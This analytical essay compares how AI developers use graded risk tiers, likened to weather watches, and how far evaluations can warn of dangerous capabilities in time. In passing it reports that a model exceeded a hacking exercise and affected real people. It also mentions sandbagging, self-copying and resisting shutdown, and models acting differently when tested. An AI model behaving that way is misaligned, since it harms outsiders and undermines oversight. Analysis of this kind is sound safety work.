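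The response therefore grows with the likelihood of the danger, as it does from a watch to a warning. But Anthropic doesn't define what triggers a stronger response. Two of its employees could disagree about whether the simple argument was still good enough for the same model, and nothing in the policy would settle it.

None of the four thresholds replaces the 2024 checkpoint. Anthropic says only that earlier or easier thresholds "may be sensible" for AI research, even though it previously had one of each.

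Anthropic now does much of its preparation on a schedule. It publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. If it determines that a model it uses internally could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has already analyzed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. Its "Frontier Safety Roadmap" sets public goals for safeguards, including ambitious research projects on protecting its systems from the best-resourced attackers. Anthropic says it had launched those projects by April 2026. They are part of its plan for the automated research threshold, so it began preparing without waiting for a model to reach that threshold.

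Continuous preparation has an advantage over a watch because a missed alert can't delay it. Its weakness is that if the danger became much more likely between two reports, no preset signal would prompt Anthropic's staff to move people or money to the problem.

### OpenAI's two levels

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, rated models as low, medium, high or critical in each area of risk. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped "low" and "medium", explaining that they "were not operationally involved" in its work. Dropping a level makes sense if nobody does anything differently when a model reaches it. OpenAI could also have kept "medium" as a watch tier by attaching an action to it, such as starting to build safeguards.

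OpenAI's two remaining levels are High and Critical. A High model needs appropriate security during development and adequate safeguards before release. A Critical model needs safeguards against severe harm during development too, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In biology, a High model could help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. A Critical model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could make one from start to finish without human help.

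OpenAI applies these levels to three "tracked categories", which are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. These categories are areas of risk, unlike Google's tracked levels, which are a lower tier of severity. A risk qualifies if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

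Risks that fall short of these criteria can go into "research categories". The five categories in 2025 included "sandbagging" (doing worse on a safety test than in real use) and a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown. OpenAI promises to study how these abilities could lead to harm, develop tests, and share summaries of its findings where feasible. The closest weather equivalent is an outlook, since the only immediate action is further study.

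Because OpenAI requires a risk to be measurable, a danger that nobody knows how to test for becomes a research category, and the company does not have to set a threshold or prepare safeguards for it. The rule is understandable, since a threshold that nobody can test is hard to enforce. But uncertainty about a severe danger should prompt some preparation as well as research, just as uncertainty about whether a storm will form gives a forecaster a reason to issue a watch.

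OpenAI includes one rule that works like a watch. If a model "appears likely to cross" a threshold, the company starts work on the safeguards even if it has not formally decided that the model has done so. The rule does not define "likely" with a test score or probability. For the formal decision, OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" on its automated tests in advance. Its Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, then reviews the results and can order a deeper investigation with human experts if it wants more evidence.

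The 2025 revision got a mixed reception. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for showing that a risk had been sufficiently reduced. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* credited the revision with clearer thinking about how tests and safeguards fit together, but objected that it "isn't much of a commitment" because it did not specify how sure OpenAI had to be that the safeguards worked. Another commentary, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, criticized dropping persuasion as a category and argued that the whole point of such a policy is to track risks "long before they become problems". OpenAI's reason was that persuasion did not meet its criteria for severe harm and needed society-wide solutions.

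OpenAI has since brought manipulation back in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with laws in California and the European Union. The framework covers risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, a far lower bar than thousands of deaths. It also restores a lower level by setting three risk tiers for most dangers. In cybersecurity, Tiers 2 and 3 correspond to High and Critical, while Tier 1 covers a model that offers little more than public resources do, or some technical help with known methods of attack. OpenAI lists no particular safeguards for Tier 1, so that tier has the same weakness as the old "low" and "medium" levels.

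### Astra, from "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI has told the public more than once that a model might be near a threshold. In June 2025, for example, it announced that its models were approaching High capability in biology and described how it was strengthening its safeguards. In August 2026 it issued a notice about a model called Astra, which concerned a level more serious than High.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on August 7 that the company could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity. A model has this capability if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert opinion and test results from the previous few days.

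OpenAI tightened the security around Astra and paused internal work with the model that did not yet meet the new requirements. It also put automatic monitors on every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and testing, and said it would have government agencies and safety organizations test the model. These actions went beyond what a watch normally requires but fell short of stopping development. They were also expensive. OpenAI estimated in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, that its monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covered.

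By then OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned training run. The doubts about Astra were only part of the reason. AI agents taking an OpenAI cybersecurity test had earlier broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI was already rebuilding its security when the alert came, so nobody can say how much it would have slowed down for the alert alone.

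Meanwhile, OpenAI gathered more evidence. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on these than OpenAI's previous model, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In assessments led by human experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser to run commands on the host computer, and gained full control of a well-protected operating system.

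The second test rightly used flaws that nobody had found, because a model could get a perfect score on the first version by remembering the answers. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model met the Critical threshold, the first model the company had placed at that level.

OpenAI released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the most capable model the company had broadly deployed, although OpenAI at first limited its most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI had restarted the large training run on August 28. It eased the restrictions because it judged that its safeguards had caught up with Astra's capabilities, which were the same in September as in August.

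The episode shows that a developer can act on a doubt while still investigating it. It also exposed a gap in OpenAI's 2025 framework, which specified no safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had promised to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified some, and expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On August 18, eleven days after the alert, it was still promising to revise the framework. OpenAI had to work out much of its response after the alert, which preset triggers and actions are supposed to prevent.

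The notice about Astra also differed from a weather watch in what was uncertain. Forecasters issue a watch because a tornado may form later, whereas OpenAI issued its notice because an existing model might already have the ability. Later tests suggest that it did. The 25 days were the time OpenAI took to become sure. Google's alert thresholds and OpenAI's June 2025 notice are closer to a forecast, since they concern future models. A developer needs both kinds of watch. More testing can settle a doubt about an existing model, but a future model can't be tested yet, so the useful action is to start building safeguards.

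### Thresholds for automated AI research

All three companies have thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research, because such a model could help build models that soon pass every other threshold. Advance notice is especially important for this capability but hard to get, since the clearest evidence is that progress has already sped up.

Google has two critical levels for models that accelerate or automate AI development. A model reaches the lower one if it "has been used" to accelerate AI development, with progress substantially faster than its historical rate. It reaches the higher one if it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost. Google can't confirm the lower level until the acceleration has happened, so any advance warning has to come from the alert threshold below it. Google may use both tests and information about its own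 rate of progress to judge how close a model is.

Anthropic considers its threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if it observes or expects a doubling of the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due to automation. In Anthropic's example, a threefold increase in computing power and a threefold improvement in methods normally combine to give a ninefold gain in a year. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81 times. Counting an expected doubling is useful because it lets Anthropic act on a forecast, but the policy doesn't say how likely the doubling must be.

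OpenAI comes closest to using its lower level as a watch for the higher one. A model is High if it helps OpenAI's researchers, compared with 2024, as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. The early indicator for Critical is an AI agent that is better at research than any human, and the late indicator is a generation of improvement taking a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months in a row. OpenAI says that by the High level it must have made significant progress on the safety and security work it will need at Critical.

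A severity scale can therefore give early notice if models reach the lower level before the higher one and the company uses the time between them to prepare. Something similar happened in cybersecurity, where OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in February 2026 and declared Astra Critical less than seven months later. But OpenAI's framework had not required it to use that time to prepare for Critical.

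### The tiers side by side

Unlike the Weather Service, which publishes probabilities for winter storms, none of the three companies publishes a probability for any of its tiers, so the likelihoods below are in words. The table leaves out Anthropic's 2023 buffer, which set off the full response early, and its threshold for novel weapons, which differs from the one for known weapons mainly in severity.

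| Tier | Likelihood | Severity | Trigger | Required action | Nearest weather tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google: alert threshold | May reach a critical level before the next full assessment | Severe | Test results, expert opinion or other information | Estimate the distance and write a response plan, which may move the threshold | Watch |
| Google: tracked level for weapons | Reached | Significant | Full assessment | Add safeguards and review the remaining risk before general release | Advisory |
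| Google: tracked level for stealth | Cannot be ruled out | Significant | Full assessment | Reassess the risk periodically and add safeguards if needed | Between watch and advisory |
| Google: critical level | Reached | Severe | Full assessment | Add safeguards, backed by a safety case, and secure the weights | Warning |
| Anthropic: autonomy checkpoint (2024) | An early sign of more autonomous models | Catastrophic, if the ability develops further | Does a wide range of two- to eight-hour software tasks | Test more and speed up work on safeguards | Watch |
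| Anthropic: known chemical and biological weapons (2026) | Reached; in 2025 "cannot rule out" was enough | Catastrophic | The company's judgment of the evidence | Keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 | Warning |
| Anthropic: misaligned AI (2026) | Plausible at first, then harder to rule out | Catastrophic | The company's judgment of access and ability | Report on the risk, with a stronger argument for safety as the risk grows | Watch that becomes a warning, with no set trigger between them |
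| Anthropic: automated research (2026) | Reached, or expected | Catastrophic | Could replace its researchers, or progress doubles | Stronger security, monitoring of all AI development, and outside review | Warning |
| OpenAI: research category | Unclear | Potentially severe | Fails the criteria for a tracked category | Study the threat and develop tests | Outlook |
| OpenAI: "appears likely to cross" | Likely | Severe | The company's judgment | Start work on safeguards | Watch |
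| OpenAI: High | Reached | Severe, by existing routes | Automated tests, then the judgment of its leaders | Secure the model and, for weapons and cyberattacks, add safeguards before release | Warning |
| OpenAI: Critical | Reached | Severe, by a new route | Automated tests, then the judgment of its leaders | Add safeguards during development, and halt until it has specified them | Warning, for a graver danger |

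## Whether AI tests can set off an alert in time

AI developers have to use tests to judge how dangerous a model is, and they need the answer while there is still time to build safeguards.

### The zone of ambiguity

In February 2026 Anthropic described biology as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models had begun to pass most of the tests that the company could run quickly and easily. As long as models failed those tests, Anthropic could argue that the risk was low. Once they passed, it could no longer make that argument, but the results weren't strong evidence of high risk either.

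Anthropic supported a large trial in a real laboratory to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous. The company complained that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

Anthropic had also hoped that reaching a threshold would help it persuade governments and other developers to act. The ambiguity spoiled that use, because a company can't easily convince others to respond when it isn't sure whether its own model has crossed the threshold.

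### A trial with 153 beginners

The largest published trial of this kind, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), shows why the evidence is hard to interpret. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Participants worked in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025.

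Half of the participants, chosen at random, could use the internet but no AI. The other half also had the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The tasks covered the main steps in building a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a virus that is not known to cause disease. Nobody gave the participants instructions or told them which materials to pick. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

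The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 participants with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without AI (6.6%).

Nine successes are too few to support a clear "no". When they planned the trial, Hong and colleagues expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed, but the tasks turned out to be far harder. They calculated afterwards that, with success so rare, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

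Other results tended to favor the AI group. In that group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers also split the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

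Whether that justifies an alert depends on which question the developer asks. The trial did not prove that AI helps beginners, so a developer looking for proof would not issue an alert. But the trial also did not rule out a doubling, which might be enough for a watch. It does give fairly good evidence against a very large effect from the models of mid-2025.

The study by Hong and colleagues gives much less evidence about later models. Participants struggled to assemble DNA partly because the models often gave them wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and the researchers note that newer tools built for biology make fewer such errors. Users may also get better at asking for help, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work. Other obstacles may last longer. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because it is easier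 to learn sterile technique by watching someone do it. The researchers warn against treating their result as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk".

The trial also illustrates Anthropic's complaint about timing. OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models while the participants were still working in the lab. The last session was on August 22, 2025, and the paper is dated February 18, 2026, by which time Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6.

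### Scores that are too high or too low to be useful

A test becomes saturated when models score close to the maximum, so it can no longer distinguish a slightly better model from a much better one. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's review of the company's second such report, noted that Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research had saturated. Anthropic still rated the risk as low, but the reviewer thought it sounded noticeably less convinced.

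Saturation is a particular problem for a tiered system. A saturated test can help to trigger an alert, but it can't justify ending one, because every later model will pass it too. It also can't provide the evidence for moving from a watch to a warning.

The opposite problem is under-elicitation, in which a test fails to draw out what a model can do, so a capable model gets a low score. One cause is refusal. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September 2026, the model tended to refuse dangerous requests, so for several tests the company used an earlier version without the training that led to these refusals. Even this version occasionally refused or did worse than it could have, although Anthropic did not think this changed its conclusions.

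Too small a budget is another cause. In one test for the higher biology threshold, the model predicts and designs RNA sequences, and Anthropic compares its score with those of 57 skilled people. The people had two to three hours, while the model had two hours with its tools and a million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes), which would cost a customer about $50. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, put the people's pay at $150 to $250 an hour and estimated that they had between two and ten times the model's resources.

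Models often do better on hard problems when they have more computing time, so the score may be too low. The reviewers suggested publishing how the score changes with the computing budget. This seems like a good way to check the test, because if the score is still rising when the budget runs out, the test hasn't measured the model's full ability.

Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, which could make any of these scores misleading.

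Under-elicitation matters because it makes passing results, which are supposed to be the reliable ones, less reliable. In the earlier base-rate example, the test caught 90% of dangerous models, and only about 0.2% of the models that passed were dangerous. If poor elicitation reduced the share caught to 50%, about 1.1% of the models that passed would be dangerous, and the developer would see no sign that anything was wrong.

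### The judgment on Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic's higher biology threshold requires that a model be able to stand in for rare weapons specialists. No quick test measures this, so the company relies heavily on the judgment of experts who have worked with the model.

Specialists developed attack scenarios with Mythos 5.1 and rated the model's help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemistry experts found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third rated it 0, meaning it offered nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search. The outside reviewers noted that only three experts had rated the model on chemistry and that there may have been fewer than ten experts in all. With so few experts, one more low rating could change the result.

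Anthropic also ran an exercise that addressed the question more directly. Five biologists with PhDs, each working with someone skilled at using AI, had 16 hours to plan a defense against an engineered crop disease. Two of the five teams had a specialist in plant diseases. Those teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans were theirs, and the best team without a specialist beat one of them on every measure.

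That looks uncomfortably like a model substituting for scarce expertise, at least on a defensive task. Anthropic agreed that the generalists had largely closed the gap, though the specialists still caught technical details that the model missed. It concluded that Mythos 5.1 was below the threshold because the model produced few new ideas, showed poor strategic judgment, and made mistakes that only an expert would notice. The outside reviewers agreed with the conclusion.

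Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 2026, and again judged that the model had not crossed the threshold. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main figures from the company's report. Graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the teams' work without the model, compared with 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September. Most participants said they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model. But no plan had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model still exaggerated how new its ideas were.

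Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews these reports in detail, agreed that the model was below the threshold but wanted to know "what kind of higher number would have triggered" it. Anthropic has not published such a number, so readers can't tell how close 15 days is to the threshold.

Mowshowitz also doubted that the method would catch a sudden step change in advance. His doubt seems justified, because Anthropic's conclusion depends on a few remaining weaknesses, and a model can improve at everything else without affecting it. If one new training method fixed those weaknesses, the model could go from clearly below the threshold to clearly above it in a single release. Mowshowitz expects that someone will eventually find a way around the models' failings, and if a user finds it, that will happen after the tests are over.

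Anthropic does have a numerical threshold for automated research, a doubling of the pace of AI progress, but the evidence there is no clearer. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated in early November that AI was speeding up research and development at Anthropic about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3 times. Anthropic decided that it had not reached the threshold, and Mowshowitz objected. The precise threshold does not help much here because the uncertainty in the estimate is larger than its distance from the threshold.

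### Models arrive in weeks, safeguards in months

Even a perfect test would be of little use if its result came too late. How early an alert must come depends on how long the response takes, and putting AI safeguards in place has taken months.

Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards seven months after publishing its plans, and they still had a gap. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the filters against biological weapons did not cover its chats with contractors until April 2026, eleven months after the filters were introduced. Contractors are a much smaller group than the public, so the gap was probably less dangerous than the number of chats in the headline makes it seem. But Anthropic didn't notice it for most of a year, which is a good reason to distrust any date on which a developer declares its safeguards finished.

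| Event | Time taken |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 to Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 5.5 to Claude Mythos 5.2 | 7 weeks |
| OpenAI's Astra, from "cannot rule out" to Critical | 25 days |
| The trial with beginners, from first session to publication | Nearly 8 months |
| ASL-3 safeguards, from published plan to activation | 7 months |
| ASL-3 safeguards, from published plan to filters on contractor chats | About 18 months |

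Most releases are only small changes, so the gap between them makes this look worse than it is. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 found that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 in biology. The company could also apply its existing safeguards to the new model on the first day. It needs new safeguards only when models improve enough to pose a new kind of danger, so it has to forecast how long that will take.

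### What a trend can forecast

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many standard tests into a single score for each model in its *Epoch Capabilities Index*. It reported in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year for two years.

A developer could use that rate to decide how early to start work on new safeguards. If they take seven months to build, the best score will rise by about 14 × 7/12 ≈ 8 points in the meantime. The developer should therefore start when its models are still 8 points below the level at which it expects trouble, which gives it a safety buffer as long as the work takes.

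However, progress is uneven. Claude Fable 5.2, the same model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, scored 174 in November. Epoch AI reported in its November 11 newsletter that this beat the earlier trend and that the previous record was 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Astra came out in early September, so the trend from there would have predicted about 172. The record rose in about two months by as much as it would normally rise in more than four. If that pace continued, a developer would need a buffer of 16 points instead of 8.

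A score two points above the forecast is a small enough miss for a planner to allow for. The bigger problem is that nobody knows which score goes with which danger. Suppose experts think that models will be able to help invent a new weapon at some score between 175 and 195. At 14 points a year, models would take 17 months to cross that range, so the forecast could be off by more than a year even if the trend held perfectly.

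A general score can also hide how much one particular ability has changed. By the index, Fable 5.2 was an unusually large step, but Mowshowitz saw only a modest improvement in its biology results. The reverse could happen just as easily, with an ordinary rise in the index and a leap in biology. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists a similar limitation in its analysis of misalignment, that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale".

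A trend is therefore about as useful as the outlook that forecasters issue several days before a storm. A developer can use it to decide to have stronger safeguards ready by next summer, but not to determine whether the model now in training is the dangerous one.

Published scores leave out models that developers have not released, which puts outsiders at a further disadvantage. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Anthropic disclosed it had a model more capable than Mythos 5, then its strongest public model. Anthropic made a similar disclosure in December. Lifland (2026) noticed in *Seth Lifland's Shortform* that an Anthropic post mentioned an internal model with a score of 186.3 on the company's own version of the index, where Fable 5.2 scores 179.4. One commenter thought this was in line with the trend, so it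 need not mean that progress has sped up. But a government that watches only public models will miss more capable ones that developers already have.

### How long before anyone can download it

The companies with the most capable models mostly keep the weights to themselves, so they can filter requests and cut off users. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone can download them and remove the safeguards. If dangerous abilities appear first in closed models, society has some time to prepare before those abilities become available to everyone, but that period may not work as a watch on its own.

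Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones depend on who measures the lag and how. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index, since January. That gap was slightly wider than in October 2025 (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Most recently, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind as of December 3, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

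The lag in cybersecurity appears to be longer. In August, Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported that Britain's government AI institute put the lag at four to seven months. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matched the closed models of six to seven months earlier.

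All of these figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models* compared public tests with private ones, whose questions developers cannot have seen, and found that the public tests understated the gap by almost a factor of two. A four-month lag might therefore be closer to eight months. The result also shows how much the estimate depends on the choice of test.

Astra, OpenAI's Critical model, is a reasonable test case. If open-weight models follow its September 3 release at the pace Barry measured, one will match it in March or April 2027. At Raschka's 93-day lag, which measures general ability, not hacking, one would have matched it in early December 2026.

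Such a period is probably most useful in cybersecurity. Defenders can use the closed model to look for flaws in their own software, and they can often fix the ones they find within weeks. In six months they could do much of this work, but not all of it, because many organizations are slow to install fixes. In biology, anyone preparing could finish less in a few months. Governments could tighten the screening of DNA orders or buy protective equipment, but they could hardly develop a vaccine against a weapon that nobody has designed yet.

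The period also has to begin with a clear signal, and in biology it didn't. In May 2025, Anthropic said for the first time that it could not rule out that a model, Claude Opus 4, had reached the lower biology threshold. If the lag was then about four months, open-weight models caught up with Opus 4 in general ability around September. Hong and colleagues published their trial, which included Opus 4, the following February. By this rough estimate, anyone who waited for the trial before deciding how worried to be about Opus 4 would have got the results about five months after models of similar ability were free to download. The estimate is rough because general ability is not the same as skill in biology.

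Other closed models catch up sooner than open-weight ones. Mantell and Stewart (October 2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had scored 166 on the capability index, level with Claude Fable 5.1 and three points below the top score. At the usual rate of progress, models gain three points in less than three months. A dangerous ability that one company discovers in its model is therefore likely to appear soon in the model of a competitor that has a different safety policy and may not have tested for it.

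A developer could lengthen the warning period by announcing what its models can do before it releases them. OpenAI did this with Astra, issuing its notice nearly four weeks before the release. The lag that Epoch AI and Raschka measure starts when a closed model becomes public, so any earlier notice adds lead time. Without an announcement, only the developer's own staff have that extra time.

A lag of three to seven months is very long by the standards of weather forecasting, but it is about as long as Anthropic took to put its first serious biology safeguards into operation, and those needed the cooperation of only one company. The lag gives society a watch period, but that period is short, its end is uncertain, and it may begin without anyone recognizing it.

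### A watch that might never end

If tests rarely give a firm answer, there is a case for an alert that does not require one. A developer can issue a watch as soon as it cannot rule out a danger, which is often all it knows for certain in the zone of ambiguity.

*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, makes this case for biology. It points out that to conclude a model has crossed the higher of the present thresholds, a developer needs evidence that it can help with nearly the whole process of making a weapon, which would be unethical to test from start to finish. But the developer can conclude that the model has not crossed it by naming just one step that is missing or in doubt. If the process has five steps, a model that helps with one and a model that helps with four get the same verdict. The essay stresses that this can happen even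 when developers act in good faith.

Bad faith or wishful thinking can also delay an alert. GovAI explains that Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026 partly because reaching a higher threshold would have required very costly safeguards or even a pause, which gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had reached it. A watch that required only modest measures would weaken that incentive.

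Anthropic already acts as if it had such a tier. It concluded that Mythos 5.1 was below the higher biology threshold but still applied extra safeguards that restrict access to sensitive kinds of biological research, as it had for Mythos 5. These were sensible precautions against a danger it thought possible but unproven. But no published trigger required them, so nobody outside the company can predict whether it will take them next time.

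The objection is that a watch based on "cannot rule out" would never end. Anthropic has been unable to rule out the lower biology threshold for its leading models since May 2025. In September 2026 the company still found it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether Mythos 5.1 had crossed that threshold, and treated the model as though it had. Models will not become less capable, and the quick tests will not become harder to pass. Tornado watches, by contrast, usually last less than a day, and people pay attention to them partly because most days don't have one.

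An alert that is always on also provides no information. If 2% of models are dangerous and every model triggers a watch, a model under a watch still has a 2% chance of being dangerous, so staff would soon start ignoring watches.

A permanent watch would also keep the strictest biology filters in place indefinitely, and those filters get in the way of legitimate scientists. For this reason, Anthropic sells the same model under two names. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards, while organizations doing biomedical or cybersecurity research can apply for access to Mythos. Having to apply is a tolerable burden for a large laboratory but probably a heavier burden for a small one.

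The objection is right about the lower threshold. After a year and a half of doubt, the filters there are no longer a response to an alert and are more like a building code in tornado country, which applies in all weather because the danger never quite goes away. That is fine as long as the protection is worth the permanent burden, but a developer should call the filters a standing rule and reserve the word "watch" for a status that can change.

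The higher threshold is a better place for a watch if the trigger is more specific than "cannot rule out". The LessWrong essay suggests using things developers can measure, such as how long a task takes or how much a human has to correct the model, and deciding in advance which results would call for more protection. Its author admits to lacking the expertise to choose the levels, but Anthropic's figures show what such a trigger might look like. If the company had announced in September that it would issue a watch once a model saved its test teams 10 working days, Opus 5.5 would have stayed below the threshold at 8.4 and Mythos 5.2 would have crossed it at 15. Announcing the threshold would also have answered Mowshowitz's question about which number matters.

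The 10 is invented, and the 8.4 and 15 are graders' estimates of how long the work would have taken without the model. Nobody has checked those estimates by having a team do the work without it. A trigger based on such uncertain numbers would sometimes cause false alarms, which is acceptable for a watch but not for stopping a release.

If models kept improving, even a specific trigger would stay met once it was reached, so the watch would need a deadline, as a winter storm watch has. A developer could promise to decide within, say, six months whether to raise the alert, cancel it or turn the precautions into a standing rule. The laboratory trial with beginners took longer than that, nearly eight months, so the developer would often have to decide without the best evidence. It would also have to start the next trial before it saw any reason for one in the current model.

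## Who issues the alert and who must act on it

If a developer promises to resolve a watch within six months, someone has to hold it to that promise, and so far developers have usually done this themselves.

An AI developer builds the model, picks the tests, decides which tier the results belong in, and pays for whatever that tier requires. By contrast, the forecasters who sent people in Bloomington and Normal to their basements had not created the storm and did not stand to make money if it missed.

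### What the developer stands to lose or gain

Declaring a higher tier costs a developer money, and OpenAI placed Astra at its Critical level in September 2026, when both it and Anthropic were preparing to go public. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described the two companies as trying to convince investors that their businesses were sound while assuring governments that their models did not pose unacceptable risks.

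Conflicts of interest can affect a model's tier even when nobody lies, because many of the judgments involved could reasonably go either way and the people making them know how each answer would affect their employer. For example, they may have to decide whether a handful of experts' ratings amount to specialist skill, or whether a research speed-up of about 1.9 times counts as a doubling.

A developer's bias can also favor raising an alarm. A company that announces its model is dangerously good at hacking is also advertising the model's abilities to customers. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies published an open letter in August 2026 warning that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. Several of these companies sell AI models, security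 products or both. They may well be right, and a hospital would be unwise to ignore them. But because a developer can gain from overstating a risk as well as from understating it, outsiders can't correct for its interest by assuming that every rating is too low.

### Why developers report on themselves anyway

The best reply is that only developers have the evidence. Radar can detect a storm without anyone's permission, but only a developer's staff can examine an unreleased model, unless they let someone in. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI were testing unreleased models when they found the weaknesses in internet cryptography that the two companies announced in December. An outside agency could not have run those tests without the companies' help.

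Health agencies have a similar problem. WHO relies on governments to report outbreaks, though governments have reasons to stay silent. The system still works tolerably well, partly because outbreaks are hard to hide when infected people travel, as two did to Kampala in May 2026.

Outsiders get far fewer clues about a model on a company's own servers. It may leave no trace until the company releases it, someone steals it or it breaks into something. The comparison with health is a fair defense of letting developers report on themselves, but this difference suggests that AI needs more outside checking than disease does.

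Government testers do some of this checking. On August 4, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its own report on how Claude Mythos 5 had behaved in a hacking exercise. The model was supposed to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) recounts that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organizations. AISI had deliberately given it internet access, which was then standard practice at the institute but no longer is. An independent tester can therefore help cause an incident as well as disclose it to the public, as AISI did here.

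### What METR found, and on whose terms

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is a good test of whether a private evaluator can check a developer. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low, up from very low in its previous report. The company then let METR review that part of the report.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with the rating as a best guess. But their main reason was that the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, rather than that Anthropic's safeguards or training would prevent it. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. For an alert system, that doubt is more serious than a disagreement about the rating,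 because a low reading gives little reassurance if it would be much the same whether or not the danger had grown.

They also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, which led them to think Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

An auditor would not have accepted the terms of this review. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their effort "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or vetoed its publication, but it redacted nothing. Its feedback changed some wording and methods but none of the conclusions.

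METR got much more access for its next review, which covered the risk that AI could automate AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But it also concluded that those models had plausibly crossed what it calls Anthropic's early warning threshold, which suggests that a watch might be overdue.

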